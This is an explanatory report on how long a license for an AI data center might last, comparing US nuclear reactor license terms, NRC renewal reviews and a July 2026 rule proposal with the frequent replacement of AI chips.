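# How long should a license for an AI data center last? Reactor license terms and the replacement of AI chips compared

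## What is a license term, and why would one matter for an AI data center?

A license is a government's permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, operating a commercial nuclear reactor requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The initial license lasts at most forty years, a limit based on economic and antitrust considerations rather than limits of the technology, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview*. The owner may then apply for twenty more years, and the NRC reviews how the plant is aging before deciding.

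Since 2023, companies, senators and academics have proposed licenses for the most advanced AI similar to those for nuclear reactors, and a few would license the data centers where developers train and run it. A reactor normally keeps the same vessel for its whole life, but the operator of an AI data center replaces the chips every few years, and each replacement can turn the same building into a much more powerful machine. Anyone who adapts the reactor license for AI therefore has to decide how long it should last, and the forty-year reactor term is not an obvious choice.

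### Licenses, registrations and reports

The license term is the period for which a license is valid. When it ends, the licensee must stop the licensed activity unless the regulator has granted a renewal, which lets the activity continue past the end of the term. The NRC calls the decision to seek renewal strictly voluntary and leaves reactor owners to judge whether it makes financial sense. A license amendment changes the license during its term and requires the regulator's approval. For example, an owner who wants to run a reactor at higher power can apply for an amendment without waiting for the license to expire.

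Registration demands less of an operator, which only enters its name and some facts on an official list so that the government knows who is doing what. A reporting duty also requires the operator to send information at fixed intervals. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes H.R. 9183, a June 2026 House bill that would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. An operator that failed to report could eventually face a penalty, but it would not need the agency's consent to keep running.

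If the government does nothing, a new applicant under a licensing law may not start, but an operator under a registration or reporting law can carry on.

Politicians do not always distinguish licensing from registration. In a framework for AI legislation that Richard Blumenthal's office published in September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body, but the text beneath called for companies to "register" with that body. It is hard to tell whether a company would need the body's approval or would only have to register.

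### Inside a compute facility

A compute facility is a data center, or a linked group of them, large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Much of the site is ordinary industrial plant: a very large shed, a grid connection with transformers and backup supply, and a cooling system, because nearly all the electricity used turns into heat. The expensive part is the racks of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI training and use require. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which is used in data centers because it can process data in parallel, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A fast network connects the accelerators so that thousands of them can work on one model at once.

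Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a May 2023 policy paper, describes the company's site near Des Moines, Iowa, where OpenAI developed GPT-4. The site had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores, more than 10,000 GPUs, and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each GPU server. It ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened in 2020, but it would be a small site now.

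Compute capacity is the number of arithmetic operations per second that a facility's installed accelerators can perform. It differs from the facility's electrical size, and officials have used both measures. H.R. 9183 sets its threshold at 50 megawatts. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an export rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 sets its threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic and is added up across linked sites. An operator who swaps old accelerators for more efficient ones on the same power supply raises the facility's total processing performance but not its megawatts, so a regulator who wrote a license in megawatts would not see the change.

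### What a term is for

A license term forces a re-examination on a known date, gives the regulator an occasion to decline to renew the license, and lets investors count on the permission for a set period. A term of the wrong length can fail to serve any of these purposes.

Suppose an operator opens a compute facility in 2027 under a forty-year license, replaces the accelerators every four years, and doubles the site's compute capacity each time. (The numbers are invented, and the doubling is probably too modest.) By 2067 the site will have held ten generations of chips, the last of them 512 times as powerful as the first. Unless some other rule intervened, such as a duty to seek an amendment, the regulator would have had to examine only the first generation. The regulator also could not decline to renew the license until 2067. If it lost confidence in the operator in 2032, it would have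 to suspend or revoke the license, which normally means that the agency must make a case against the company, whereas at renewal the company must make the case for itself. Investors seem to do well out of the long term, but it gives them less certainty than it appears to. A legislature that finds a facility hundreds of times more powerful than the one it had in mind is unlikely to wait until 2067 to reopen the matter, and lenders could not plan for the date it chose.

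If the same facility had a six-month license, the regulator would review each generation of chips eight times, mostly find what it found before, and soon start copying from the last file. Refusal would also lose its force, because under the US Administrative Procedure Act a licensee that applies for renewal in good time keeps its license until the agency has decided, so an agency with a backlog would be extending licenses by default. Meanwhile, lenders would be financing a building meant to last decades on half a year's permission. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams. The article raises the reverse problem, that commitments on this scale give a company a powerful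 reason to resist any pause. Both worries are sound, and the certainty that makes a facility possible to finance also makes it harder for a regulator to refuse renewal later.

### Who has proposed licensing, and for how long

The clearest proposal to license the facility itself came in 2023 from Microsoft, which owns such facilities. It suggested requiring a license to operate data centers used for highly capable models. To get one, operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps comply with export controls. Licensed operators would then share threat intelligence with model developers and the regulator, verify their customers' identities, possibly report training runs above a certain size, and keep the ability to intervene if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure went wrong. Microsoft modeled the proposal on regulation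 of telecommunications and critical infrastructure, and on anti-money-laundering rules for banks. It did not cite the NRC in the chapter on this proposal, and it proposed no license term or renewal procedure.

Other proposals would regulate data centers without quite licensing them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), recommends inspecting large new data centers and more firmly enforcing a reporting rule, then in force under an executive order, for sites able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. It also discusses future chips whose operating licenses a regulator could tie to an authorized training run. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, paired permits with hardware monitoring in two model bills, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) and *Model Legislation* (2025). In the 2025 bill, the permits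 rest on audits by independent private firms.

Most proposals would require permission for the model or its developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two possible licenses, one for deploying a model widely and one for developing it, and reserves both for the highest-risk activities. It also quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who wanted licensing to cover the amount of compute as well as the models. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would require developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to take part in a federal evaluation program. Developers who deployed without doing so would owe $1,000,000 a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a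 bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written its rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer statutes that cover large AI developers as companies, whatever models they build, so on their view a facility would be the wrong thing to license.

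Several writers on AI policy refer to nuclear regulation by name. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) begins his case for a new agency with the NRC and says he would prefer a similar commission of about five members. He writes that it "might" have the authority to issue licenses, but adds, "This is not clear." *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the NRC as one of three models for approving frontier AI, alongside the agencies for aviation and for food and drugs. It borrows two features of reactor regulation: the pairing of a construction permit with an operating license, and built-in accident prevention, which for AI would mean isolating systems from outside networks and preventing the theft of models. It also likens chips to fissile material, which is the closest any of these writers comes to a reactor-style license for a compute facility.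 In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's former safety lead believes releases of frontier models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would copy the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at nuclear plants.

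Some comparisons between AI and the nuclear industry refer to bodies other than the NRC. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident so that experts from each company could inspect the others' plants. (A member of the institute's advisory board wrote the article.) At the international level, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes its models from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not license them, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its domestic part is closer to licensing, with advance approval of frontier training runs, audits of data centers, and a possible government ban on rule-breaking companies accumulating large numbers of advanced chips.

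There is very little on how long an AI license would last. Sunstein's sixteen notes don't address it, and neither do the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 or Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. One reason may be that these proposals treat approval as a single decision, in which an agency tests a finished model and the model is either released or withheld. That kind of approval needs no expiry date, so the question of duration can be put off for a model license. It arises at once for a compute facility, which runs day and night for years while its contents change.

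### Does any country license compute facilities?

The United States did not license AI data centers at the end of 2026. The data center bills listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey written after the November midterms, deal with energy, water, taxes and the cost of grid connections, while the safety bills apply to models and their developers. One of the safety bills, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but that power has no term attached. Democrats won both houses and seem eager to legislate on AI, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged on December 1 that it was still unclear what form the legislation would take.

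The US government does license computing indirectly, through export controls on chips. Under the November export rule, a supplier needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Companies already providing remote access on that scale have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The license governs whom a data center may serve, so a site with no such customers could grow to any size without needing one under this provision.

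Elsewhere the pressure comes mostly from electricity and land. Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026) reports that Norwegian lawmakers are considering a licensing system for data centers alongside auctions for grid access. The European Commission has proposed zones in which permitting would take no more than twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* reports that Thailand asked operators in September to suspend 49 projects until it had a law for large data centers. Singapore may be the exception. Compute Forecast's *Singapore’s AI Data Center Standard*, an opinion article of December 2026, presents the country's AI data center licensing as a template for "compute permits". But a permit to build or power a data center need not cover how much computing is done there. No clear case was found of a country that licenses facilities for their compute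 capacity.

### The main doubt about the nuclear model

Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* notes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). But a facility license would rely on counting chips and buildings, which are bulky, expensive and use a lot of power. Microsoft called AI data centers "an effective control point" for that reason. This argument holds only while frontier AI needs large concentrations of hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that the case for compute-based rules would weaken if algorithms improved enough or developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

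Another complaint is that nuclear licensing hinders newcomers. The NRC wants test data before it licenses a new reactor design, but the reactor entrepreneur Matt Loszak objects in Reason's *Nuclear Power* (2026) that nobody can produce the data without the license. An AI regulator could create the same problem by requiring proof of how a model behaves at a scale that no one is yet allowed to train. Limiting licenses to the riskiest activities, as *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends, would spare most developers, but not the few at the frontier, who are the ones a compute facility license is for.

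## Why are reactors licensed for forty years and renewed for twenty?

The forty-year and twenty-year limits are legal rules, not estimates of how long a reactor lasts. The forty-year limit on a reactor's first license comes from section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, and only Congress can change it. The twenty-year limit on renewals comes from a regulation the NRC wrote in 1991. The agency can replace that regulation itself, and in July 2026 it proposed to do so.

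### Where the forty years came from

The first Atomic Energy Act, of 1946, barred private companies from owning reactors, though it let the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, license lesser uses such as work with isotopes. Bechhoefer (1970), in *Antitrust Powers of the AEC*, traces the licensing sections of the 1954 Act to that earlier scheme. Each license under the 1946 Act had to run "for a specified period", after which the commission could renew it. The commission also had to refuse or attach conditions to a license if the licensee's activities might foster a monopoly. The drafters feared that one firm would monopolize a spectacular invention. A history that Bechhoefer quotes gives the example of a pill that would heat a house for a year when dropped into a pail of water.

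When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it carried these provisions into sections 102 to 105, with commercial licenses in section 103 and antitrust in section 105. So the statute already contained both fixed license periods and antitrust controls eight years before any utility could apply for a power reactor license.

That explains why a reactor license has an end date, but not why it lasts forty years. The NRC's public brochure *Reactor License Renewal and Subsequent Renewal* (2018) repeats that Congress had economic and antitrust reasons for the number, but does not explain why they led to forty years rather than thirty or fifty. The usual guess is that the term was based on loan periods. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) says that forty years matched the financing horizon of a large power plant and kept a utility from holding a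 license indefinitely, but gives no source for the financing claim. The claim is plausible, because a lender wants the license to outlast the loan, while an antitrust lawyer wants an early chance to reopen it, and forty years could well be a compromise.

The forty-year limit had no technical basis when Congress set it, but it acquired one as engineers designed to it. The NRC acknowledges that manufacturers may have engineered some structures and components for a forty-year service life because of the license term. Designers had little reason to prove that a part would last sixty years when the license ran for forty. When the agency wrote its renewal rules in 1991, it conceded that the original licensing might not have fully considered aging problems that appear after year forty.

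### How a renewal works

The NRC adopted Part 54, the section of its regulations that governs renewal, in December 1991 and revised it in 1995. It issued the first renewed license in 2000. Under paragraph 54.31(b), a renewal can add no more than twenty years to the existing expiration date. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, gives the agency's original reason for the limit, which was that renewing every twenty years would provide "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what engineers understood about aging. The NRC also noted in 1991 that it might revisit the limit once it had more experience.

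The NRC had to decide what would happen to the unused years of a license when an owner renewed early, and it considered two designs. A "tack-on" license would sit idle until the old one ended and then begin. A "supersession" license would replace the old one at once and run for the unused years plus the extension. The NRC chose supersession, so an owner who renews early loses nothing:

length of the renewed license = years left on the old license + up to 20 years

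Under paragraph 54.17(c), an owner cannot apply for renewal with more than twenty years left on the license. The remaining years plus the twenty-year renewal therefore never exceed forty, the most that section 103 allows. In 1995 the NRC gave two reasons for this filing limit. It wanted a plant to have run long enough to reveal any aging problems before the owner applied, and it wanted utilities to have time to plan a replacement if the agency refused. It has since exempted several plants from the limit, based on experience at similar ones.

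A license can be renewed any number of times. The NRC calls a renewal from sixty to eighty years "subsequent license renewal".

### One reactor's dates

Unit 1 of the Hatch plant in Georgia has gone through the whole sequence of licensing and renewal. The dates below come from Nuclear News' *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months* (2026) and the NRC's list of applications, or follow from them under the Part 54 rules.

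| Date | Reactor's age | Event | License then runs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | 0 | First license begins | August 2014 |
| August 1994 | 20 | Earliest date to apply for a first renewal | August 2014 |
| January 2002 | 27 | NRC grants the first renewal | August 2034 |
| August 2014 | 40 | Original end date passes; earliest date to apply for a second renewal | August 2034 |
| May 2025 | 50 | Owner applies for the second renewal | August 2034 |
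| June 2026 | 51 | NRC grants the second renewal | August 2054 |
| August 2034 | 60 | Second extended period begins | August 2054 |
| August 2054 | 80 | License ends unless the NRC renews it again | |

In January 2002 the unit had twelve years and seven months left on its original license, so its first renewed license had a term of thirty-two years and seven months. The second renewed license, issued with a little over eight years left on the first, has a term of about twenty-eight years.

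The NRC made its two renewal decisions more than 24 years apart, when the reactor was 27 and 51 years old. The second decision covers operation 28 years into the future, so "renewed for twenty years" understates how far ahead the agency commits itself. Under the same carry-over rule, if a compute facility's renewals lasted five years and its operator could apply up to five years early, a single decision could cover ten years of operation.

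### When the review runs late

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a reactor's license stays in effect while its owner waits for a renewal decision, if the application was "timely and sufficient". The NRC's version of this rule, 10 CFR 2.109, has traditionally required power reactor owners to file at least five years before expiration to qualify.

Indian Point Unit 2, north of New York City, shows how long this protection can last. Its forty-year license was due to expire in September 2013, while opponents were still contesting the renewal. The reactor ran lawfully without a renewed license until the NRC issued one in 2018.

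Most owners never need the Administrative Procedure Act to keep their licenses in force during a review, because they file so early. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* records a long delay that began in February 2022, when the commissioners ruled that the agency's 2013 general environmental study of renewals had not considered second renewals. The ruling affected six plants, and the staff did not publish a revised study until August 2024. One of the six, Point Beach in Wisconsin, applied in November 2020 and waited until September 2025 for a decision. Its older unit would not reach year sixty until October 2030, so the owner still had five years to spare. A two-year license would leave too little time for this, and an operator whose review ran late would depend on the Act almost at once.

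### How many reactors have renewed, and how fast

Nearly every operating US reactor has had a first renewal. By June 2026, 25 reactors at 13 plants had also received a second, and the NRC had granted 16 of those since the start of 2025. Owners had told the agency they planned 24 more applications, the last in 2034.

Reviews have become much faster. Robinson, a single reactor in South Carolina, received its second renewal on April 23, 2026, less than twelve months after the NRC accepted the application. World Nuclear News' *US plant cleared for extended operation in record time* called it the fastest renewal review in the agency's history. Hatch followed on June 11, also within twelve months of acceptance. The NRC accepts an application about a month after it arrives, and the Hatch review took nearly thirteen months from arrival.

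How much faster renewal reviews have become depends on the comparison. Nuclear News reported in *In quickest review, NRC approves 20-year renewal for Robinson* (2026) that the process had "typically taken 18 months", but by the time of the Hatch approval it put the average for earlier second renewals at about two and a half years. Eighteen months was the NRC's target. The longer figure includes the plants that waited for the environmental study, so some of the apparent gain comes from the end of that delay.

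The twelve-month deadline comes from Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations and speed up its decisions. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that contested renewals will generally follow a twelve-month schedule under a hearing rule published in November 2026. Another November rule would end the compulsory referral of renewal applications to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC finished with Robinson and Hatch before either change, so these rules don't explain how quickly it handled them.

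### The proposal of July 2026

In the same executive order, Trump told the NRC to reconsider how long a renewed license lasts and to extend the period "as appropriate based on available technological and safety data". The agency responded on July 1, 2026, with a proposed rule of more than 550 pages that covers most of reactor licensing. The rule would change license renewal in four main ways.

The maximum renewal would rise from twenty years to forty. A reactor in its first term could go from forty years to eighty in one renewal, one licensed to sixty could go to a hundred, and one licensed to eighty could go to a hundred and twenty. The NRC's technical guidance covers only the first eighty years, so owners seeking longer licenses would have to consider for themselves what it leaves out.

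Forty-year renewals would also force the NRC to abandon supersession, in which a renewed license replaces the old one immediately. Any years left on the old license plus forty would exceed the limit in section 103, so the NRC would issue tack-on licenses that begin when the old license ends. A tack-on license could become outdated during a wait of several years, and the owner would have to bring it into line with the plant's current licensing basis (all the requirements and commitments that bind the reactor at the time) before it began. Conditions in today's renewed licenses also require the owner to put new aging programs in place before the extra years start. A tack-on license would not yet be in force during that preparation, and the NRC has not settled how to make such conditions binding, so it has asked the public.

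The change would also remove the twenty-year filing limit. An owner could apply at any time during the current operating period, so the owner of a five-year-old reactor could in principle get permission to run it until year eighty. The NRC argues that experience across the industry can substitute for a young plant's own record. It admits that this is less true of new designs with unfamiliar materials, whose owners would have to explain how they would handle the uncertainty.

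Finally, owners could propose their own criteria for the aging review, based on how much each part contributes to the risk of an accident. The NRC rejected such methods in 1995 because it doubted the quality of the risk data and models, but it now considers them much improved. It would still not let an owner drop a part from the review solely because parts of that kind had been reliable so far.

The proposal would also change early site permits, which settle most safety and environmental questions about a location before anyone applies to build there. These permits now last up to twenty years, and two of the six that the NRC has issued are close to that age and still unused. The agency objects that the renewal date is unrelated to any change in the permit or to the holder's plans. Under the proposal, the permits would never expire, but findings that can go out of date, such as those about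 earthquakes, nearby industry and population, would stay settled for only twenty years unless the holder updated them. Setting separate terms for a permit and the evidence behind it could suit a compute facility, whose chips change faster than its building.

A manufacturing license, which allows a company to build reactors of an approved design in a factory, now lasts between five and fifteen years. Nobody has yet received one under the current rules. The NRC wants to raise the maximum to forty years, for both first licenses and renewals. This would match the term for certified reactor designs, which the NRC raised from fifteen years to forty in July 2025, and would spare holders frequent renewals. The NRC believes the change would not reduce safety, because the agency could still impose new requirements during the term if a problem emerged.

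### Arguments over longer renewals

The NRC bases its case for forty-year renewals on experience. Most US reactors have already operated for more than forty years, its inspectors have confirmed that owners find and fix aging problems in time, and it has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of aging that owners could not address. It adds that a renewal does not guarantee that a plant will run for the full period, because the aging programs exist to catch deterioration before it becomes a safety problem.

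That experience covers operation after year forty but does not reach year sixty. Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois will be the first of the 25 reactors with second renewals to pass sixty years, in December 2029. The proposal would allow the NRC to license reactors to a hundred years before any US power reactor has run for sixty. The agency's 1991 argument for checking its understanding every twenty years seems stronger for the years after sixty than it was for the first renewals. In explaining the limits on alternative criteria, the NRC warns that new forms of deterioration may emerge and known ones may speed up.

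The NRC's reply, that inspection will catch what the renewal review misses, depends on having experienced inspectors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

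The public questions at an August meeting were milder. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that some participants asked whether longer terms would mean longer reviews. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, replied that the agency still intended to review good applications in a year. Another participant asked whether owners of small modular reactors, which are likely to have shorter lifetimes, could one day seek forty-year renewals. Sampson said that an applicant could ask for less. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, supported greater efficiency in its written comment, but McGuire, who summarized it, also wrote that the NRC must keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment. Neither the questions nor the summary directly challenged forty-year renewals.

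The comment period closed on August 31, and Nuclear News expected a final rule in December 2026. As of December 4, the NRC did not appear to have issued one, so the twenty-year limit still applied.

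## What does a reactor renewal review examine, and what does it leave out?

In a renewal review under Part 54 of its regulations, the NRC checks how an owner will manage the aging of certain parts during the extra years of operation. It does not re-examine the whole plant or ask whether it would license the same design today. It leaves those matters to the inspections and rules that apply to every reactor all the time, an approach critics have objected to since the 1990s. A separate environmental review under Part 51 runs alongside.

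### Which systems are in scope

The owner starts by listing the equipment that falls under section 54.4. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor License Renewal Safety*, a public summary of the process, gives three groups:

- safety equipment, which keeps the reactor's cooling water contained, shuts the reactor down and keeps it shut down, or limits the release of radiation beyond the site;
- other equipment whose failure could stop safety equipment from working;
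- equipment that the owner relies on to comply with NRC rules on fire, harsh conditions around electrical equipment, sudden cooling of the reactor vessel, failure to shut down automatically, and loss of AC power.

Supporting equipment could make this list almost endless, since most things in a plant support something else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995) sets out the present form of Part 54 and the reasons for it. Several commenters wanted to count only equipment whose failure would "directly" prevent a safety function, because otherwise owners might have to trace third- and fourth-level support systems. The NRC left out the word "directly" but told owners that they could ignore hypothetical chains of failure unless these were already part of the plant's licensing basis or had happened before.

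The Sierra Club wanted the renewal review to cover all of a plant's equipment, because a minor failure could go unnoticed for a long time and cause a catastrophe. The NRC replied that its criteria already covered what mattered most to safety and avoided an unwarranted re-examination of the entire plant. The narrower review saves a great deal of work, but it also means that owners look hardest at failures someone has already anticipated.

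### Two tests for each part

The owner identifies which parts of the equipment in scope need an aging management review. It then does the review, to show how it will control the parts' wear, and the NRC staff check the result. Under section 54.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Contents of application*, a part needs this review if it does its job "without moving parts or without a change in configuration or properties" and the owner does not replace it after a fixed period or at the end of a qualified life (the time for which the owner has shown that it will work). The NRC calls such a part passive and long-lived.

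The regulation lists 20 kinds of passive part, including the reactor vessel, piping, the containment, electrical cables and electrical cabinets. It also lists 22 kinds of part that owners can leave out of the review. These include motors, diesel generators, air compressors, cooling fans, ventilation dampers, switchgear, the control rod drive, snubbers (shock absorbers for pipes), three kinds of instrument for pressure and water level, pumps (except their casings) and valves (except their bodies). They also include "transistors, batteries, breakers, relays, switches, power inverters, circuit boards, battery chargers, and power supplies". The NRC describes neither list as complete.

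A transistor counts as active even though it has no moving parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 1995 that a change in properties includes a change of state, and a transistor changes state when it switches.

The three parts below show how the tests work.

| Part | Moves or changes state? | Replaced on a schedule? | Aging management review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | No | No | Yes |
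| Pump motor | Yes | Makes no difference | No |
| Seal replaced every five years | No | Yes | No |

The casing around the pump stays in the review even though the motor does not, because the casing holds back water under pressure without moving. The seal would also stay in if the owner replaced it only when it began to leak. The NRC decided not to exclude passive parts that owners replace according to their condition, because someone has to notice the condition first. An owner can still argue that its own inspections are good enough, but it must do so in its application.

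### Why moving parts drop out

The NRC excludes active parts from the renewal review because their decline is easy to see. Plant staff can check how much water a pump delivers, how long a valve takes to close, or whether a relay trips. About every eighteen months, a typical plant simulates a major loss of cooling water together with a loss of outside power to check that the emergency generators start and pick up their loads in the right order.

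Engineers can't directly test a pipe's resistance to an earthquake. They can measure its wall thickness and check its supports, but they have to infer the rest. Cables were a harder case. One commenter argued that any fault in them would show up at once in normal operation, but the NRC disagreed, because heat and radiation can crack a cable's insulation without stopping the cable from working. The cable might then fail during an accident.

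Parts replaced on a schedule are a simpler case because each new part starts with no accumulated aging. If the replacement interval is right, no part gets old enough to fail from age, however long the plant runs.

### What an aging program must contain

For each part that meets both tests, the owner must show that it will manage the effects of aging well enough for the part to keep doing its job. Reviewers consider the part's material, its surroundings, the damage those surroundings could cause, and the program that would detect it.

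According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an acceptable aging management program generally has ten elements. The owner defines which parts the program covers, what preventive action to take, what to measure, how to detect damage, how to track it over time, and what result would be unacceptable. The owner also plans corrective action, a way to confirm that the correction worked, administrative controls, and the use of operating experience. For a heat exchanger, for example, staff might measure the tube walls at every refueling outage and replace the unit once they had plugged a certain number of tubes.

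Most of these programs come from an NRC catalog, the Generic Aging Lessons Learned report, which matches kinds of damage with programs the agency has already judged adequate. A second version covers operation from year sixty to year eighty. If the owner adopts a program from the catalog, NRC staff audit whether it matches. Specialists spend their time on departures from the catalog and on newly emerging problems. The NRC describes the catalog as one acceptable way to manage aging, so an owner can propose another.

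### Why the vessel's age matters

Of all these parts, the reactor vessel shows most clearly why a regulator might care how long a plant runs. Neutrons from the core strike the steel wall and knock atoms out of place. This damage builds up for as long as the reactor operates, hardening the steel and raising the temperature below which it is brittle rather than tough.

In normal operation the vessel is hot enough that embrittlement doesn't matter. The danger is an accident that sends cold emergency water into the vessel while it is still under high pressure. The inside of the wall cools and tries to shrink while the steel behind it stays hot, which puts the inner surface under tension. Engineers call this pressurized thermal shock. If the steel has become brittle at that temperature, a small flaw could grow into a crack through the wall, and the plant has no spare vessel.

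The NRC's rule on the subject, 10 CFR 50.61, applies to pressurized water reactors, the more common US type. Owners estimate the rise in the changeover temperature, in degrees Fahrenheit, with this formula:

rise = CF × f<sup>(0.28 − 0.10 log f)</sup>

Here f is the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimeter of the wall, in units of 10<sup>19</sup>, and CF is a factor that depends mainly on the copper and nickel in the steel. Owners add the rise to the steel's starting temperature and a safety margin, then compare the total with a limit, which is 270°F for plates and lengthwise welds.

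Suppose the steel has a CF of 100, its starting temperature and margin add up to 145°F, and f grows by 1 every twenty years. (These numbers are invented, and they put the vessel close to the limit on purpose.)

| Years of operation | f | Rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 119°F | 264°F |
| 60 | 3 | 129°F | 274°F |
| 80 | 4 | 136°F | 281°F |

A reactor vessel can meet the embrittlement limit for forty years of operation but exceed it for sixty, only because it would run longer. Each further twenty years adds less embrittlement than the last, so a vessel with a comfortable margin at year forty may well have one at year eighty. The owner of a vessel over the limit could rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the wall, carry out a more detailed safety analysis, or heat the steel to repair some of the damage.

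### Calculations that assumed forty years

A time-limited aging analysis is a safety calculation that assumed a fixed operating period and that the owner must redo or justify for a longer one. It must concern the aging of equipment in scope, assume a period set by the current license term, and support a conclusion about whether the equipment can do its job. The owner must also have relied on it in a safety decision, and it must be part of the plant's licensing basis. The NRC need not have reviewed it before. Some of these calculations are in an owner's files because an engineering code required them, and the NRC may first review them at renewal.

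The regulation allows three ways to deal with each one, which the examples here illustrate with invented figures.

1. The owner shows that the old analysis still holds. Designers may have allowed for 200 cycles of heating and cooling, for instance, while the plant is on course for only 150 by year sixty.
2. The owner extends the calculation to the end of the new period, as the table above does for the vessel.
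3. The owner manages the aging instead, for example by counting the cycles and repairing or replacing the part before it reaches 200.

The NRC expected each plant to have relatively few of these analyses. Besides embrittlement, it mentioned metal fatigue, corrosion, loss of tension in the steel tendons that squeeze a concrete containment, and the qualification of electrical equipment for harsh conditions. An owner who keeps replacing a part on a schedule shorter than the license term has nothing to recalculate for that part. Owners must also justify any exemption from NRC rules that depends on one of these analyses.

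Revisiting old calculations for a renewal can be risky for a plant's owner. At Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, renewal work raised questions about the reactor vessel, and the owner retired the plant rather than demonstrate that the vessel still complied with its license. The NRC called this an economic decision by the utility but agreed that the case showed how renewal work can jeopardize a plant's current operation.

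### The finding the NRC must make

Under section 54.29 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Standards for issuance of a renewed license* (1995), the NRC may renew a license if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep operating in line with its current licensing basis. That finding must cover the aging of the parts on the owner's list and the time-limited analyses. The environmental review must also be complete, and the NRC must have addressed any request to waive one of its rules in that case.

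Reasonable assurance is less than certainty. In 1994 the Department of Energy worried that the draft wording might require owners to prove that parts would never fail, and the NRC rewrote it to require that aging be "adequately managed". The owner does not need to have finished all the work when the NRC decides, because the finding covers actions that "have been or will be taken". The NRC is therefore approving a plan for a period that may be decades away, and it relies on later inspections to check whether the owner carries it out.

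### Why the NRC narrowed the review in 1995

The 1991 version of Part 54 required owners to look for "age-related degradation unique to license renewal". This was very hard because parts age continuously, and nobody had found a kind of aging that would begin only after year forty. Owners were already running programs against most kinds of aging, and it was unclear how far those programs counted. The agency also came to think that tracing every mechanism of aging "could constitute an open-ended research project", so it changed the review to focus on whether a part would still work.

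The 1991 rule also covered everything for which a plant's operating limits set a minimum working condition. At many plants this included weather instruments and other equipment with little bearing on public safety, and the NRC later dropped the category.

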